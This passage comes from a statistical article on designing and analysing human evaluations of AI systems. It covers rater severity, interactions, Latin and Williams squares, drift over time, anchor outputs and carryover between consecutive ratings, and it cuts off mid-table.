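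An orthogonal allocation removes differences in rater severity from the comparison even if one rater supplies most of the ratings, but it gives that rater's preferences more weight. If Rater 1 in the preference table supplies three-quarters of each system's ratings, A leads by 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1 point. To recover the panel's view, the analyst has to calculate each rater's gap and then average the gaps with equal weight.

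An incomplete design doesn't record every rater's opinion of every system. In the balanced design for seven systems, only Raters 1, 2 and 3 score system A, so the ratings contain no information about what the other four raters think of it. Suppose Rater 1 likes A a point more than everyone else does, and the raters agree about everything else. If all seven raters scored all seven systems, this would add 0.14 points to A's lead over each of the others. In the incomplete design, even after the correction for severity, it adds 0.43 points to A's lead over B and D, which Rater 1 also scored, and 0.29 points to its lead over the other four systems.

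### Aliasing in the 4 by 4 square

A Latin square covers every rater-system pair, but on only one item each. Suppose every output deserves a 5, but each rater has a favorite system and gives it 2 extra points. Rater 1 favors A, Rater 2 favors B, Rater 3 favors C and Rater 4 favors D. In the 4 by 4 square from earlier, they give these scores:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
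| Rater 1 | A: 7 | B: 5 | C: 5 | D: 5 |
| Rater 2 | B: 7 | C: 5 | D: 5 | A: 5 |
| Rater 3 | C: 7 | D: 5 | A: 5 | B: 5 |
| Rater 4 | D: 7 | A: 5 | B: 5 | C: 5 |

All four raters judged their favorite system on item 1, so four impartial raters and an easy first item would produce the same 16 numbers. Statisticians call two effects *aliased* when a design gives them the same pattern in the data, so no analysis can tell them apart.

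This favoritism does not distort the comparison between systems, which all average 5.5. Each rater scores each system once, so preferences enter the averages just as they would in a complete design. An interaction between raters and items can distort the comparison. Suppose the raters have no favorite systems but each has a favorite topic: Rater 1 likes item 1, Rater 2 item 4, Rater 3 item 3 and Rater 4 item 2. If each gives 2 extra points to the output they see on that topic, all four bonuses go to system A, which averages 7 while the others average 5.

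| Interaction | Effect it can imitate in a Latin square |
|---|---|
| Rater-by-system | Item |
| Item-by-system | Rater |
| Rater-by-item | System |

Each of these interactions has nine degrees of freedom in a 4 by 4 square. Three coincide with the effect in the right-hand column, and the other six go into the error.

Using more items reduces the error that raters' reactions to particular items add to the system comparison. If those reactions have a standard deviation of 1 point, they alone give the difference between two systems a standard deviation of 0.71 points in a single square with one item per column, and 0.14 points with 25 items per column. Adding items does not average out raters' preferences for particular systems.

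### What randomization repairs

The standard way to randomize such a design is to shuffle whole rows and whole columns, which keeps it balanced. In an example from the textbook chapter *Row-Column Designs*, eight judges each taste four wines, and the planner starts with two 4 by 4 squares side by side. After the shuffle, every judge still tastes every wine once, but chance decides which judge gets which sequence.

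In the favorite-topics example, a shuffle would usually spread the extra points across several systems. Averaged over all possible shuffles, each system would benefit equally, so the expected false lead is zero. But a study uses only one shuffle, which can favor some systems by chance, and randomization cannot remove that imbalance or show how large it was.

Randomization does not guarantee a valid test either. In 1935 Jerzy Neyman told the Royal Statistical Society that the usual F-test for Latin squares tended to find differences that did not exist. Sabbaghi and Rubin (2014), in *Comments on the Neyman-Fisher Controversy and Its Consequences*, found that Neyman had made an algebraic mistake that left the interactions between treatments and the rows and columns out of the expected residual. With the correct formulas, the difference between two treatments' averages is still unbiased, but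 the error term can be too large or too small.

Sabbaghi and Rubin give two 3 by 3 Latin squares in which the treatments have identical true averages. In one, the expected residual mean square is larger than the expected treatment mean square (252.07 against 172.38), and in the other it is smaller (4.96 against 6.77). In complete blocks, the expected residual mean square is never the smaller of the two when the treatments' true averages are equal. These expected values do not determine how often the test gives a false positive, which depends on the whole distribution of possible results.

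They also stress that assessing such interactions requires replication, which a single Latin square lacks. In an AI evaluation, this means having the same raters work through several squares with new items and new arrangements. If Rater 1 scores system A unusually high on items 1, 7 and 12, the items are unlikely to be the explanation.

### Plots and Tukey's test

The simplest way to see what kind of disagreement a study contains is to plot each rater's average score for each system. The systems go along the horizontal axis, the scores go up the vertical axis, and each rater gets a line. Parallel lines mean that raters differ only in severity. In *Exploring Interaction Effects in Two-Factor Studies using the hiddenf Package in R*, Franck and Osborne (2016) suggest centering each line on its own average, which removes severity and makes the remaining differences easier to compare.

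Two raters' lines can cross even when both rank the systems identically. In the scale-use table, Rater 1 scores the systems 8, 5 and 2, and Rater 2 scores them 6, 5 and 4, so their lines cross at B. Two raters prefer different systems only if one rater's line rises between two systems where the other's falls.

Small samples also produce reversals by chance. Suppose every rater truly finds A better by 0.3 points, the error variance of a rating is 0.64, and each rater scores ten outputs per system. About one rater in five would still score B higher on average, and nearly half of three-rater panels would include at least one such rater. The plot therefore needs a confidence interval for each rater's gap.

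If raters score many items, the analyst can test for interaction directly by dividing the interaction mean square by the residual mean square. For the three-rater example, this gives 1 / 0.5 = 2, with p = 0.22. When only one number per rater and system is available, as in a published table of averages, estimating the full interaction leaves no degrees of freedom for error.

John Tukey's test from 1949 gets around this by looking for a single pattern, which costs one degree of freedom:

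rating = overall mean + rater effect + system effect + ν × rater effect × system effect + error

The null hypothesis is that ν (the Greek letter nu) is zero. A positive ν means that lenient raters see wider gaps between systems. A negative ν means that they see narrower gaps, as happens when their scores cluster near the top of the scale. The averages in the three-rater example fit the pattern exactly with ν = 1/3. Rater 3's effect is 1.5 and A's is 1, so the extra term is 1/3 × 1.5 × 1 = 0.5, the amount by which Rater 3's average for A exceeds the additive prediction of 8.

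Tukey's test checks for a pattern that depends on severity, so it can miss disagreement unrelated to severity. Each pair of raters in the scale-use, gap-size and preference tables has equal averages, so the product of the rater and system effects is zero in every cell, and the test would detect no disagreement in any of the three tables.

Franck and Osborne analyzed bacteria from four turkey processing plants over five years. Tukey's test found no interaction between plant and year (p = 0.71), and neither did Mandel's more flexible test, which gives each plant its own slope (p = 0.95). A third test, which tries every way of splitting the plants into two groups with different patterns over time, did find an interaction (p = 0.033 after correction for the seven possible splits). It separated the two plants that peaked in the third year from the two that peaked in the fourth. Tukey's and Mandel's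 tests could similarly miss a disagreement between two camps of raters with different favorites.

### The mixed assessor model

Sensory scientists, who use panels to score the taste, smell or look of products, have met these problems for decades. Their *mixed assessor model* splits rater-by-system interaction in two. Kuznetsova and Brockhoff (2016), in *Tutorial for the SensMixed application*, write it as

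Yᵢⱼₖ = μ + aᵢ + νⱼ + βᵢxⱼ + dᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼₖ

Here i is the rater, j the system (a product, in their case) and k the repeat. The model contains the overall mean μ, the rater's severity aᵢ, the system effect νⱼ (unrelated to Tukey's ν) and the error εᵢⱼₖ. The new term is βᵢxⱼ, where xⱼ is the distance of system j's average from the overall average and βᵢ measures how much more or less rater i spreads the systems apart than the panel does. The βs sum to zero. The term dᵢⱼ, which Kuznetsova and Brockhoff label disagreement, contains the rater-system interaction that βᵢxⱼ cannot explain.

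In the scale-use table, the systems' averages are 7, 5 and 3, so the x values are 2, 0 and −2. Rater 1's scores lie 3, 0 and −3 from that rater's average, 1.5 times as far, which makes β 0.5. Rater 2's β is −0.5. The scaling sum of squares is (0.5² + 0.5²) × (2² + 0² + 2²) = 4, which is the entire interaction. The same calculation for the other tables gives:

| Table | Scaling | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
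| Scale use | 4 | 0 |
| Gap size | 1 | 3 |
| Preference | 0 | 4 |

The model separates out differences in how raters use the scale well, but its disagreement term doesn't distinguish raters who differ only on how much better one system is from raters who prefer different systems. Telling these apart requires calculating the gap between systems in each rater's scores, or plotting the scores by rater.

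The model tests for differences between systems against rater disagreement alone, rather than the whole rater-system interaction, because raters' use of the scale can enlarge or shrink a real difference but cannot create one. If the systems do not differ, there is nothing to enlarge or shrink. A few raters' idiosyncratic preferences, however, can make equal systems appear to differ. The estimated size of a difference does depend on how widely raters spread their scores, and the model's confidence limits allow for this.

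Results from sensory panels show both consequences. Brockhoff, Schlich and Skovgaard (2015), in *Taking individual scaling differences into account by analyzing profile data*, applied the model to 8,619 attributes from 369 datasets and found significant scaling differences in 45.3% of the attributes. Product differences were significant for 66.1% of attributes under the model, compared with 60.3% under the traditional analysis. However, the model's confidence limits were wider in 72.6% of cases, which made the size of the product differences less certain.

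*The Mixed Assessor Model and the multiplicative mixed model* (2018), a later paper by sensory researchers, qualifies the gain in power. It suggests that a proper test would treat the product and scaling effects jointly, so a significant result would not concern the average difference alone. *Critical evaluation of assessor difference correction approaches in sensory analysis*, by Smilde and Næs, warns against choosing the scaling correction that gives the largest F ratio. Corrections can change the distribution that F follows when products do not differ, so a larger F is not necessarily stronger evidence.

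The main obstacle to using this method in AI evaluations is their small size. The software that Kuznetsova and Brockhoff describe runs its full mixed assessor analysis only on balanced data with at least three products. In their example, eight assessors scored 12 combinations of television set and picture twice on 15 attributes. A comparison of two language models by three raters is too small for the mixed assessor model, because two systems leave no degrees of freedom for disagreement. The x values are also the panel's own averages. If the systems hardly differ, those averages mostly reflect a few raters' preferences, and stretching them has little meaning.

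Ratings of several qualities can show why a rater's gaps are wide. *Multiplicative decomposition of the scaling effect in the Mixed Assessor Model* divides each panelist's scaling into a general habit and a sensitivity to particular attributes. By the same logic, a rater who spreads scores widely for fluency, accuracy and tone probably just uses more of the scale, while one who does so only for accuracy may notice errors that others miss. Converting ratings to z-scores would shrink both raters' wide gaps.

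### Many-facet Rasch models

The mixed assessor model treats ratings as numbers. Many-facet Rasch models, which compare neighboring rating categories, can also include a rater-by-system term. For an evaluation of AI systems, the equation is

log( P(rating = k) / P(rating = k − 1) ) = system quality − item difficulty − rater severity − threshold k − rater-by-system term

The rater-by-system term acts as extra severity that one rater applies to one system. A value of 0.69 halves the odds that the rater chooses the higher of two neighboring categories for that system. Users of the Rasch approach treat a large term as a finding about the rater or the rating scale. They look for the cause instead of adjusting the model until it fits.

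Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used these models to compare human and AI raters of hate speech. The human ratings came from 11,143 annotators, who had labeled 50,070 social media comments on ten questions, from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. Nine language models answered the same questions. On the scale derived from the human ratings, all nine were less severe than the median person, which here means they flagged comments more readily.

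A single severity per model hid variation across questions and target groups. Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each combination of model and question, and 30 of the 90 were significant, whereas chance alone would produce about nine even at a 10% cutoff. All nine models applied the overall hate speech label more readily than their general severity predicted, but they were generally more reluctant to say that a comment dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide. Of the 126 terms for the group a comment targeted, 82 were significant. All the models had a lower threshold for comments about Muslims, and most had a higher one for comments about gay people.

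The language models and humans in the study also largely agreed on order but disagreed about the size of some differences. A scale built from the models' ratings alone put the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but it placed the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide much further apart. A researcher who checked only the correlation would have missed this difference.

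The raters in that study judged comments written by people, so its interaction terms do not measure preferences between AI systems. The same method applies if systems replace target groups. But with thousands of comments, even a small term can be statistically significant, so an evaluation needs to report how large the terms are as well as how many are significant.

### Noise to average out, or a finding

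Statisticians argued about what such interactions mean long before anyone evaluated a language model. Neyman wanted to know which crop variety would yield more across a whole field, and considered it "immaterial" whether two varieties reacted a little differently to local soil. Sabbaghi and Rubin quote two statisticians who disagreed. Oscar Kempthorne replied in 1952 that a researcher should want to discover that treatments work differently on different plots and to explain why. David Cox went further in 1958, arguing that if effects vary substantially, the average may not be very helpful, extending it to new cases is hazardous, and the experiment should be laid out to detect and explain the variation.

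Neyman's position suits a decision that applies to everyone. A company that must install one system for all its staff has reason to care about the average, as does a farmer who will sow one variety across a field. The position also suits tasks with an accepted standard. *A tale of two models* (Engelhard, Wang and Wind, 2018) compared 20 raters' scores for 100 school essays with scores from three experts, and counted both an unusual spread of scores and an interaction as forms of inaccuracy. If two translators disagree about whether a sentence omits a word, one of them is wrong, and training may help more than reporting each opinion separately.

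An analyst can check whether a rater consistently prefers one system by splitting the items into two halves and calculating the gap between the rater's scores for the two systems in each half. If the gaps match, they reflect the rater's preference rather than ordinary noise.

When quality is partly a matter of taste, the average also depends on who the raters are. If 60% of people prefer A by one point and 40% prefer B by one point, a panel with the same mix gives A a lead of 0.2 points, while a panel with the proportions reversed gives B that lead. Neither average matches any individual's preference, since everyone sees a full point of difference. If users can choose their own system, knowing how preferences are split is more useful to them than knowing the average.

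This favors reporting results by rater group, but comparing groups takes more raters than comparing the systems overall. If a panel divides into two equal groups and raters vary equally within each, the difference between the groups in the gap between systems has twice the standard error of the overall gap. Detecting a group difference as large as the overall gap therefore takes about four times as many raters. If the groups are chosen after looking at the scores, the comparison also needs a correction, as in the test of all seven splits of the turkey plants.

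Each group also needs several raters. In the audiology evaluation, the AI's lead was 0.84 points larger in Chinese than in English, but leaving out the one rater who scored only Chinese consultations cuts that difference roughly in half. The human audiologists also differed between the languages, and Li and colleagues conclude that their design cannot separate the effect of language from differences between the raters or between the audiologists. They published every rater's gap, so readers can see how much one person contributed.

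## Learning, fatigue and drift

Raters learn the task, get tired and change their standards as they work, and these changes can bias even a balanced comparison. Suppose a rater becomes harsher by 0.1 points with every output and scores 20 outputs from A, then 20 from B. B's outputs come 20 places later than A's on average, so the drift lowers B's average score by 2 points more than A's. Scoring both systems equally often would cancel a constant offset, but it doesn't cancel this drift.

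Mixing the order of the systems' outputs helps keep drift from biasing the comparison. In the order A, B, B, A, system A's positions (1 and 4) and system B's (2 and 3) both average 2.5, so steady drift cancels. But learning is usually fastest at the start. A new rater might score the first output 1 point too high, the second 0.4 too high, the third 0.1 too high and the fourth correctly. This adds 0.5 to A's average and 0.25 to B's, leaving a false gap of 0.25 points.

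The table compares four ways to order 20 outputs from each system. It uses the learning curve just described, with no error after the third output. For orders that involve chance, it gives the standard deviation of the false gap.

| Order | Steady drift of 0.1 per output | Learning curve |
|---|---|---|
| All of A, then all of B | 2 | 0.075 |
| All 40 outputs shuffled | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Pairs of one A and one B, shuffled within each pair | 0.02 | 0.03 |
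| A, B, B, A, ten times | 0 | 0.025 |

Shuffled pairs remove nearly as much drift as the fixed pattern and make it harder for the rater to guess which system comes next.

### Shared, individual and system-specific drift

*Shared drift* affects every rater in the same way. It cancels exactly if each system appears equally often in each position across the raters. If one rater scores all of A first, another scores all of B first, and both become harsher by 0.1 per output, their false gaps are +2 and −2, which average to zero. A shared learning curve also cancels. If one rater uses the order A, B, B, A and another uses B, A, A, B, the false gaps are +0.25 and −0.25.

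*Individual drift* differs between raters. If the second rater becomes harsher by only 0.05 per output, the false gaps are +2 and −1, and their average is 0.5. When the order is assigned to raters at random, the leftover error is as likely to favor one system as the other, so individual drift adds noise. If the rate of drift has a standard deviation of 0.05 points per output across raters, and every rater finishes one system before starting the other, drift alone gives the average gap from ten raters a standard deviation of 0.32 points. Shuffled pairs would reduce this to less than 0.01, because they nearly balance the systems' positions in each rater's sequence as well as across raters.

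*System-specific drift* changes the difference the study is meant to measure. Suppose a rater gradually learns to spot A's typical errors and scores each output from A 0.05 points lower than the last, while B's scores don't change. Over 20 outputs, A's average falls by 0.05 × 9.5 = 0.475 points. Reordering the outputs can't prevent this, because the drop in each score depends only on how many of A's outputs the rater has already seen. With 100 outputs per system, A's average would fall by about 2.5 points, so the measured gap depends on how long the study runs.

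Both gaps may be valid. People who use an assistant every day may learn to notice the same errors, while someone who asks it a single question will not. Calculating the gap separately for the first and second halves of each rater's work shows whether it is changing.

Fatigue can also shrink the measured gap between systems without making raters harsher. If a tired rater gives every fifth output a 4 without reading it, a true one-point gap becomes 0.8 points. Balancing the presentation order spreads the careless ratings evenly across the systems but doesn't restore the missing 0.2 points.

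### Position in the design and in the model

In their paper on *PLanet*, a language for specifying experiments, Bielicke, Berger and colleagues (2026) define counterbalancing as having each condition occur equally often at each position across the participants' orders. A Latin square with raters as rows and positions as columns meets this definition. Bielicke and colleagues warn that such designs rest on assumptions about time effects and interactions that researchers often overlook. For ratings, the main assumption is that a given position raises or lowers every system's scores by the same amount.

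Balancing every position is impractical when each rater scores hundreds of outputs. The planner can instead treat the session as a blocking factor, giving each rater the same number of outputs from every system in each session and shuffling small sets within it. This design addresses two problems that Quellmalz (1980), in *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process*, distinguished in writing assessment: raters may gradually depart from the agreed criteria within a session, or apply them differently from one session to the next.

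The statistical model can include position too:

rating = overall mean + system + rater + item + shared slope × position + rater's own slope × position + error

The shared slope is the average rater's change per output, and the rater's own slope is a random slope for position. In the notation of the lme4 software, a version that also allows system-specific drift is

```
lmer(rating ~ system * position + (1 + position | rater)
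     + (1 | rater:system) + (1 | item) + (1 | item:system))
```

The term `system * position` includes the effects of system and position and their interaction. The interaction measures how much the gap between systems changes with each output. If the analyst counts positions from the middle of the study, the system effect is the gap at the midpoint. Adding `(1 | rater:session)` allows a rater's severity to differ between sessions. With only a few raters, giving each one a separate fixed slope is safer.

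Balancing the order of outputs works better than correcting for drift in the analysis. If a rater scores 20 outputs from system A and then 20 from system B, the analyst has to estimate the drift from the trend within each system. This makes the variance of the estimated gap between the systems four times as large as in a balanced order, so the 40 ratings are only as informative as ten balanced ones. The correction also assumes that drift is linear. If the rater's standards changed just as B's outputs began, the change would look like a difference between the systems.

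Standard formulas for choosing a sample size leave out time. *Argus* (Wang, Eiselmayer and colleagues, 2020) presents a planning tool that simulates experiments with fatigue and practice effects, so researchers can see how these would affect the chance of detecting a difference.

### Drift in essay marking and text annotation

Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, had ten raters mark 134 student essays over four days. Each rater marked a quarter of the essays each day, in their own random order. The model estimated a separate severity for each rater on each day, on a scale where the standard deviation of essay quality is about 1.

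Four of the ten raters drifted noticeably. Two became harsher by 0.18 after the first day, and one became more lenient by 0.46 over the first three days. The fourth became more lenient on the second day and then harsher by 0.58 over the next two days. The other six changed little. On the first day, the harshest rater was 1.38 above the most lenient, so the largest shift was less than half the initial spread between raters.

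Uto's model starts each rater's severity from the previous day's value, lets it rise or fall, and estimates how much it tends to change for each rater. A single time effect for all the raters would have hidden most of the drift, since some became harsher while others became more lenient. A straight line for each rater would have fitted the fourth rater badly. To test the model, Uto asked three extra raters to become steadily harsher, become steadily more lenient, or alternate, and the model recovered all three patterns.

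Studies of text annotation have found learning at the start and signs of fatigue later. In *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018), annotators sped up over roughly their first 25 tweets. Faster labeling doesn't show that severity changed, but a change in how people work is a reason to treat early ratings as practice. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) looked for annotators on "autopilot", who repeat a label without much thought. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches. The increase was clear for two of the three annotators, and agreement fell fastest in the same late batches. Runs also lengthen when a batch contains more texts of one kind, so run length alone can't prove fatigue.

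Drift can also be abrupt. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers, one annotator labeled 5.6% of recent examples as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in a second batch on a different day, though the rate was flat within each batch. Because the examples came in random order, the jump raised the rate for every group of papers alike, so it affected comparisons between groups less than the rates themselves.

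A rater's accuracy can both rise and fall within a single session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined crowdworkers who each labeled 200 images in one session. One worker's accuracy improved over the first images, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. The researchers picked this worker because the drift was distinctive, so the case doesn't show how common this pattern is.

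Drift may also matter little once scores are averaged. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* summarizes an analysis of school tests with score ranges of 432 to 582 points. Raters became slightly harsher on some tasks and moderately more lenient on others, but the total effect on a student's score was less than one point. In an evaluation with three raters, however, opposite drifts are much less likely to cancel, and the systems being compared may differ by only a few tenths of a point.

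### Raters of AI outputs

The largest study of drift among people judging AI uses data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one, for a tie or for "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analyzed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions did not change. "Both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% overall, and their share for the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. At that rate, a model judged five months after an equally good one would have looked about 8.5 percentage points worse on this measure.

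The voters wrote their own prompts, which could have become harder over time, but controlling for the prompts' language, content and difficulty lowered the trend only to 1.63 points. The trend was 1.90 points when Chen and colleagues compared each voter with their own earlier votes, though they identified voters by network address, which several people can share. New voters were also harsher the later they arrived, by 1.25 points per month, so replacing experienced voters with new ones would not have restored the old standard.

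In 2024, "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points, but the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Shared drift would produce this pattern, because a higher standard applies to both answers on the screen. The stronger model's share fell during the first months of the data, but those months had few votes and few models.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the drift was the same for every model. For each of 18 models, they estimated the monthly changes from pairs without that model, then subtracted those changes from the votes on pairs with it. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Four models still had a significant trend, three upward and one downward, whereas chance alone would produce about one. Voters may have learned to notice particular models' faults, but a change in how a company ran a model could have the same effect.

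Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied three reviewers who scored recordings of an AI agent conducting job interviews. One reviewer covered every batch from March to August 2026, and a stricter one joined in May. In the nine batches they shared, the stricter reviewer scored 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations lower than the first. The gap varied more than chance would explain (p = 0.015) but showed no trend, so a constant correction would be roughly right over several months but unreliable for a single batch.

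The stricter reviewer's arrival hid a rise in scores. The raw scores showed no trend, but scores adjusted for the reviewers rose by 0.10 standard deviations a month. The adjusted scores would have risen in the same way if both reviewers had become more lenient together. Zhang and Esposito acknowledge that they cannot distinguish this from a real improvement in the agent using their data.

### Anchor outputs

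Repeatedly scoring the same *anchor* outputs can show whether the system or the rater has changed. *Who Drifted* (2026), which concerns AI models used as judges, defines an anchor set as a fixed collection of items with frozen human labels, chosen before monitoring starts. A change in the system moves the scores for its new outputs but not for the anchors, while a change in the judge moves both.

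Educational testing programs monitor human raters for drift. *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition* (2007) used benchmark essays to look for changes in readers' severity and accuracy. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, describe the common practice of rescoring responses from an earlier test during a later one. Programs may choose equal numbers of responses from each score category, so that rare scores are covered, or match the original score distribution.

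Raters can remember anchors and repeat their earlier scores, which would hide drift. The annotators in *IMPACTeen* (2026), a dataset of persuasion aimed at teenagers, labeled 30 texts, then 174 or 175 others, and then the first 30 again without access to their earlier answers. The study of antithesis hid its repeats among the other examples. One annotator kept the original label for 61 of 80 repeats and the other for 67. The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to something else, which suggests inconsistency more than a shift in standards.

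Detecting drift in a single rater takes many anchors. If the error variance of a rating is 0.64, scoring 30 anchors twice measures the rater's shift with a standard error of 0.21 points, so a shift of 0.4 points is barely detectable. Detecting system-specific drift also requires anchors from every system. With 15 anchors from system A and 15 from system B, the standard error of the difference between their shifts is 0.41 points for one rater and 0.13 for the average of ten raters.

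### Sixty hours of rating

Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) report an unusually demanding crossed study in *Response drift across frontier large language models*. Each of 47 volunteers rated ten AI models' answers to 62 questions, for a total of 29,140 ratings. "Drift" in the title refers to how far the answers depart from an expert's reference answer, not to changes in the raters. The raters did have time to change, though, since each spent about 60 hours on the task, typically over 30 days.

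The researchers set the viewing orders with a Latin square and told raters to do no more than 60 ratings per session. If all 60 hours went to rating, each answer took about six minutes, and a full session would have lasted nearly six hours. Raters reported working one to four hours a day, so they would rarely have reached the limit.

Balanced orders protect this comparison well against shared drift, but not perfectly, because each position has 47 ratings, which cannot be divided equally among ten models. The remaining imbalance is too small to explain the main result, a gap of about 1.1 points on the five-point scale between the two leading models and the other eight. Those eight were only 0.12 points apart, so a small remaining effect of drift could change their ranking. Drift specific to individual raters adds noise, which averaging over 47 raters reduces.

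The Latin square does not protect against raters recognizing a model's style. Before the rating phase, each participant put all 62 questions to all ten models through the models' own websites and saved the answers. Aledhari and colleagues removed the models' names before the rating, but by then the raters had seen 62 answers from each named model. A rater who recognized a favorite model could have scored it higher in every position. Having one group collect the answers and another rate them would have prevented this.

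The analysis doesn't test for drift, because its statistical model has an effect for each AI model and random intercepts for participants and questions, but no term for position or for raters' preferences among AI models. Any drift became part of the residual, which made up 36% of the variance. No rater scored the same answer twice, so there are no repeated ratings to use as anchors when checking for drift. If the researchers kept the viewing orders, they could add position to the statistical model without collecting new ratings.

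### Training before, correction after

Aledhari and colleagues' raters also trained beforehand. They practiced on five questions with example answers that experts had already rated, discussed them as a group, and had to agree with the experts at least 80% of the time before starting. Such practice can keep the steepest part of the learning curve out of the data, but it may be a weak test of individual raters. If each practice question had one example answer, a rater who usually agrees with the experts only 60% of the time would pass on one attempt in three.

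The measure of agreement also matters. Raczynski (2014) randomly assigned 66 essay raters to train alone or in groups, then had them all score the same 50 essays. More than 99% of their scores were within one point of the experts' scores, but a rater who was always one point too harsh would reach 100% on this measure. Raczynski therefore counted only exact matches as accurate.

Passing a test at the start doesn't show that a rater will stay consistent for weeks, and experience may not help much. Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater effects on essay scoring*, found that new raters, experienced raters and team leaders had similar accuracy, which changed over time in similar ways. Training has another limit in AI evaluations meant to capture ordinary users' preferences, because teaching raters to agree with experts changes whose opinion the study measures.

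Correcting scores after the study uses the raters' actual behavior, but estimates of their severity go out of date. *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework* tested this on a US medical licensing exam and found that adjustments based on raters' severity at one time could become much less useful over several months, and in some cases may have become counterproductive. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed raters of an English writing exam from 2002 to 2014 and found that individuals' severity and consistency were not stable, which made them hard to predict from one year to the next. Zhang and Esposito's solution is to estimate severity again in every batch, with some recordings going to two reviewers and at least one reviewer working on all the batches.

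As with severity, correcting for a rater's shift between sessions doesn't change the gaps between systems if each session is balanced. Correction matters most when balance is impossible, such as when raters scored system A in March but system B did not exist until August. It is then best to have the August raters score A's saved outputs again, mixed in with B's. If they can rescore only 30 of A's outputs, the estimated shift still has a standard error of 0.21 points per rater, which adds uncertainty to the comparison between A and B.

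## Influence of the previous output

*Carryover* is the effect of the output a rater has just seen on the next score. It differs from drift, which depends on how long the rater has been working. Under *contrast*, a good output makes the next one look worse. Under *assimilation*, the next score moves toward the previous one, so a good output raises the score of the one after it. Raters can also commit the *gambler's fallacy*, expecting a bad output after accepting several in a row, which looks much like contrast in the scores.

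The term comes from crossover trials in medicine, where each patient takes two treatments in turn and the first may still be active when doctors measure the second. The usual model for such trials also fits a rater who scores one output after another:

rating = overall mean + rater + position + direct effect of this system + carryover from the previous system + error

The *direct effect* is what the evaluation is trying to measure. The first output in a session has no carryover.

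### Two systems in two orders

Suppose half the raters score system A's output and then system B's, and the other half score them in the reverse order. A's output deserves a 6 and B's a 5. Because of contrast, an output scored after A's loses 0.4 points, and one scored after B's gains 0.2.

| Order | First score | Second score | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | A: 6 | B: 5 − 0.4 = 4.6 | 1.4 |
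| B, then A | B: 5 | A: 6 + 0.2 = 6.2 | 1.2 |

The average gap is 1.3 points instead of 1. To see where the extra 0.3 comes from, write a and b for the direct effects, p1 and p2 for the position effects, and cA and cB for the carryovers from A and from B. Each rater's own severity cancels when one of their scores is subtracted from the other, which leaves

- A first: (a + p1) − (b + p2 + cA)
- B first: (a + p2 + cB) − (b + p1)

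In the average of the two lines, the position effects cancel too:

average gap = (a − b) + (cB − cA) / 2

The bias is half the difference between the two carryovers, here (0.2 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.3. If both systems shifted the next score by the same amount, there would be no bias, however large the shift. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) proves that there is no bias even when carryover differs from person to person, as long as its average is the same in both orders.

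Contrast widens the gap between a good system and a bad one, and assimilation narrows it. The example would give 0.7 if the signs of the carryovers were reversed. Carryover in drug trials usually resembles assimilation. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* gives the example of a placebo that seems to work because some of the earlier drug's effect remains.

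Each rater's first score contains no carryover, but using only first scores turns the study into one where each system has its own raters, which makes the comparison less precise. Liu and Zhang show this with a survey experiment that asked people about spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor". The standard error of the difference was 0.033 when they used both answers and 0.070 when they used only the first.

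### Longer sessions

Most raters score many outputs in a row, so the effect of carryover depends on how often each system follows the other. The table uses the same carryovers as before, with 20 outputs from each system and a true gap of 1.

| Order | Measured gap |
|---|---|
| All of A, then all of B | 0.45 |
| A, B, A, B and so on | 1.59 |
| Pairs of one A and one B, shuffled within each pair | 1.30 on average |
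| All 40 outputs shuffled | 1.015 on average |
| A, B, B, A, ten times | 1.02 |

Shuffled pairs protect well against drift but poorly against carryover. The second output in a pair always comes from the other system, so A follows B three-quarters of the time. Adding raters does not help, because every rater's sequence has the same tendency. A full shuffle of 40 outputs typically produces an error of about 0.09 points in either direction, but these errors average out if each rater has a different shuffle.

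If the planner shuffles within sets that contain both systems equally often, the average bias is the difference between the carryovers divided by the size of the set. Here, sets of ten would leave an average bias of 0.06. The pattern A, B, B, A handles both problems well, though raters may notice it.

### Williams squares

With more systems, a Latin square of presentation orders balances positions but not necessarily neighbors. Here each row is one rater's order, built by shifting the row above by one place:

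| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Rater 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Rater 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Rater 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

System 2 comes right after system 1 in three of the four rows and comes first in the other. If system 1 is so good that raters score whatever follows it 0.4 points lower, system 2 loses 3 × 0.4 / 4 = 0.3 points on average, while systems 3 and 4 lose nothing.

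Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, showed how to avoid this. The first row zigzags between low and high numbers (1, 2, 4, 3), and each later row adds 1 to the row above, with 4 going back to 1:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Neighboring pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1→2, 2→4, 4→3 |
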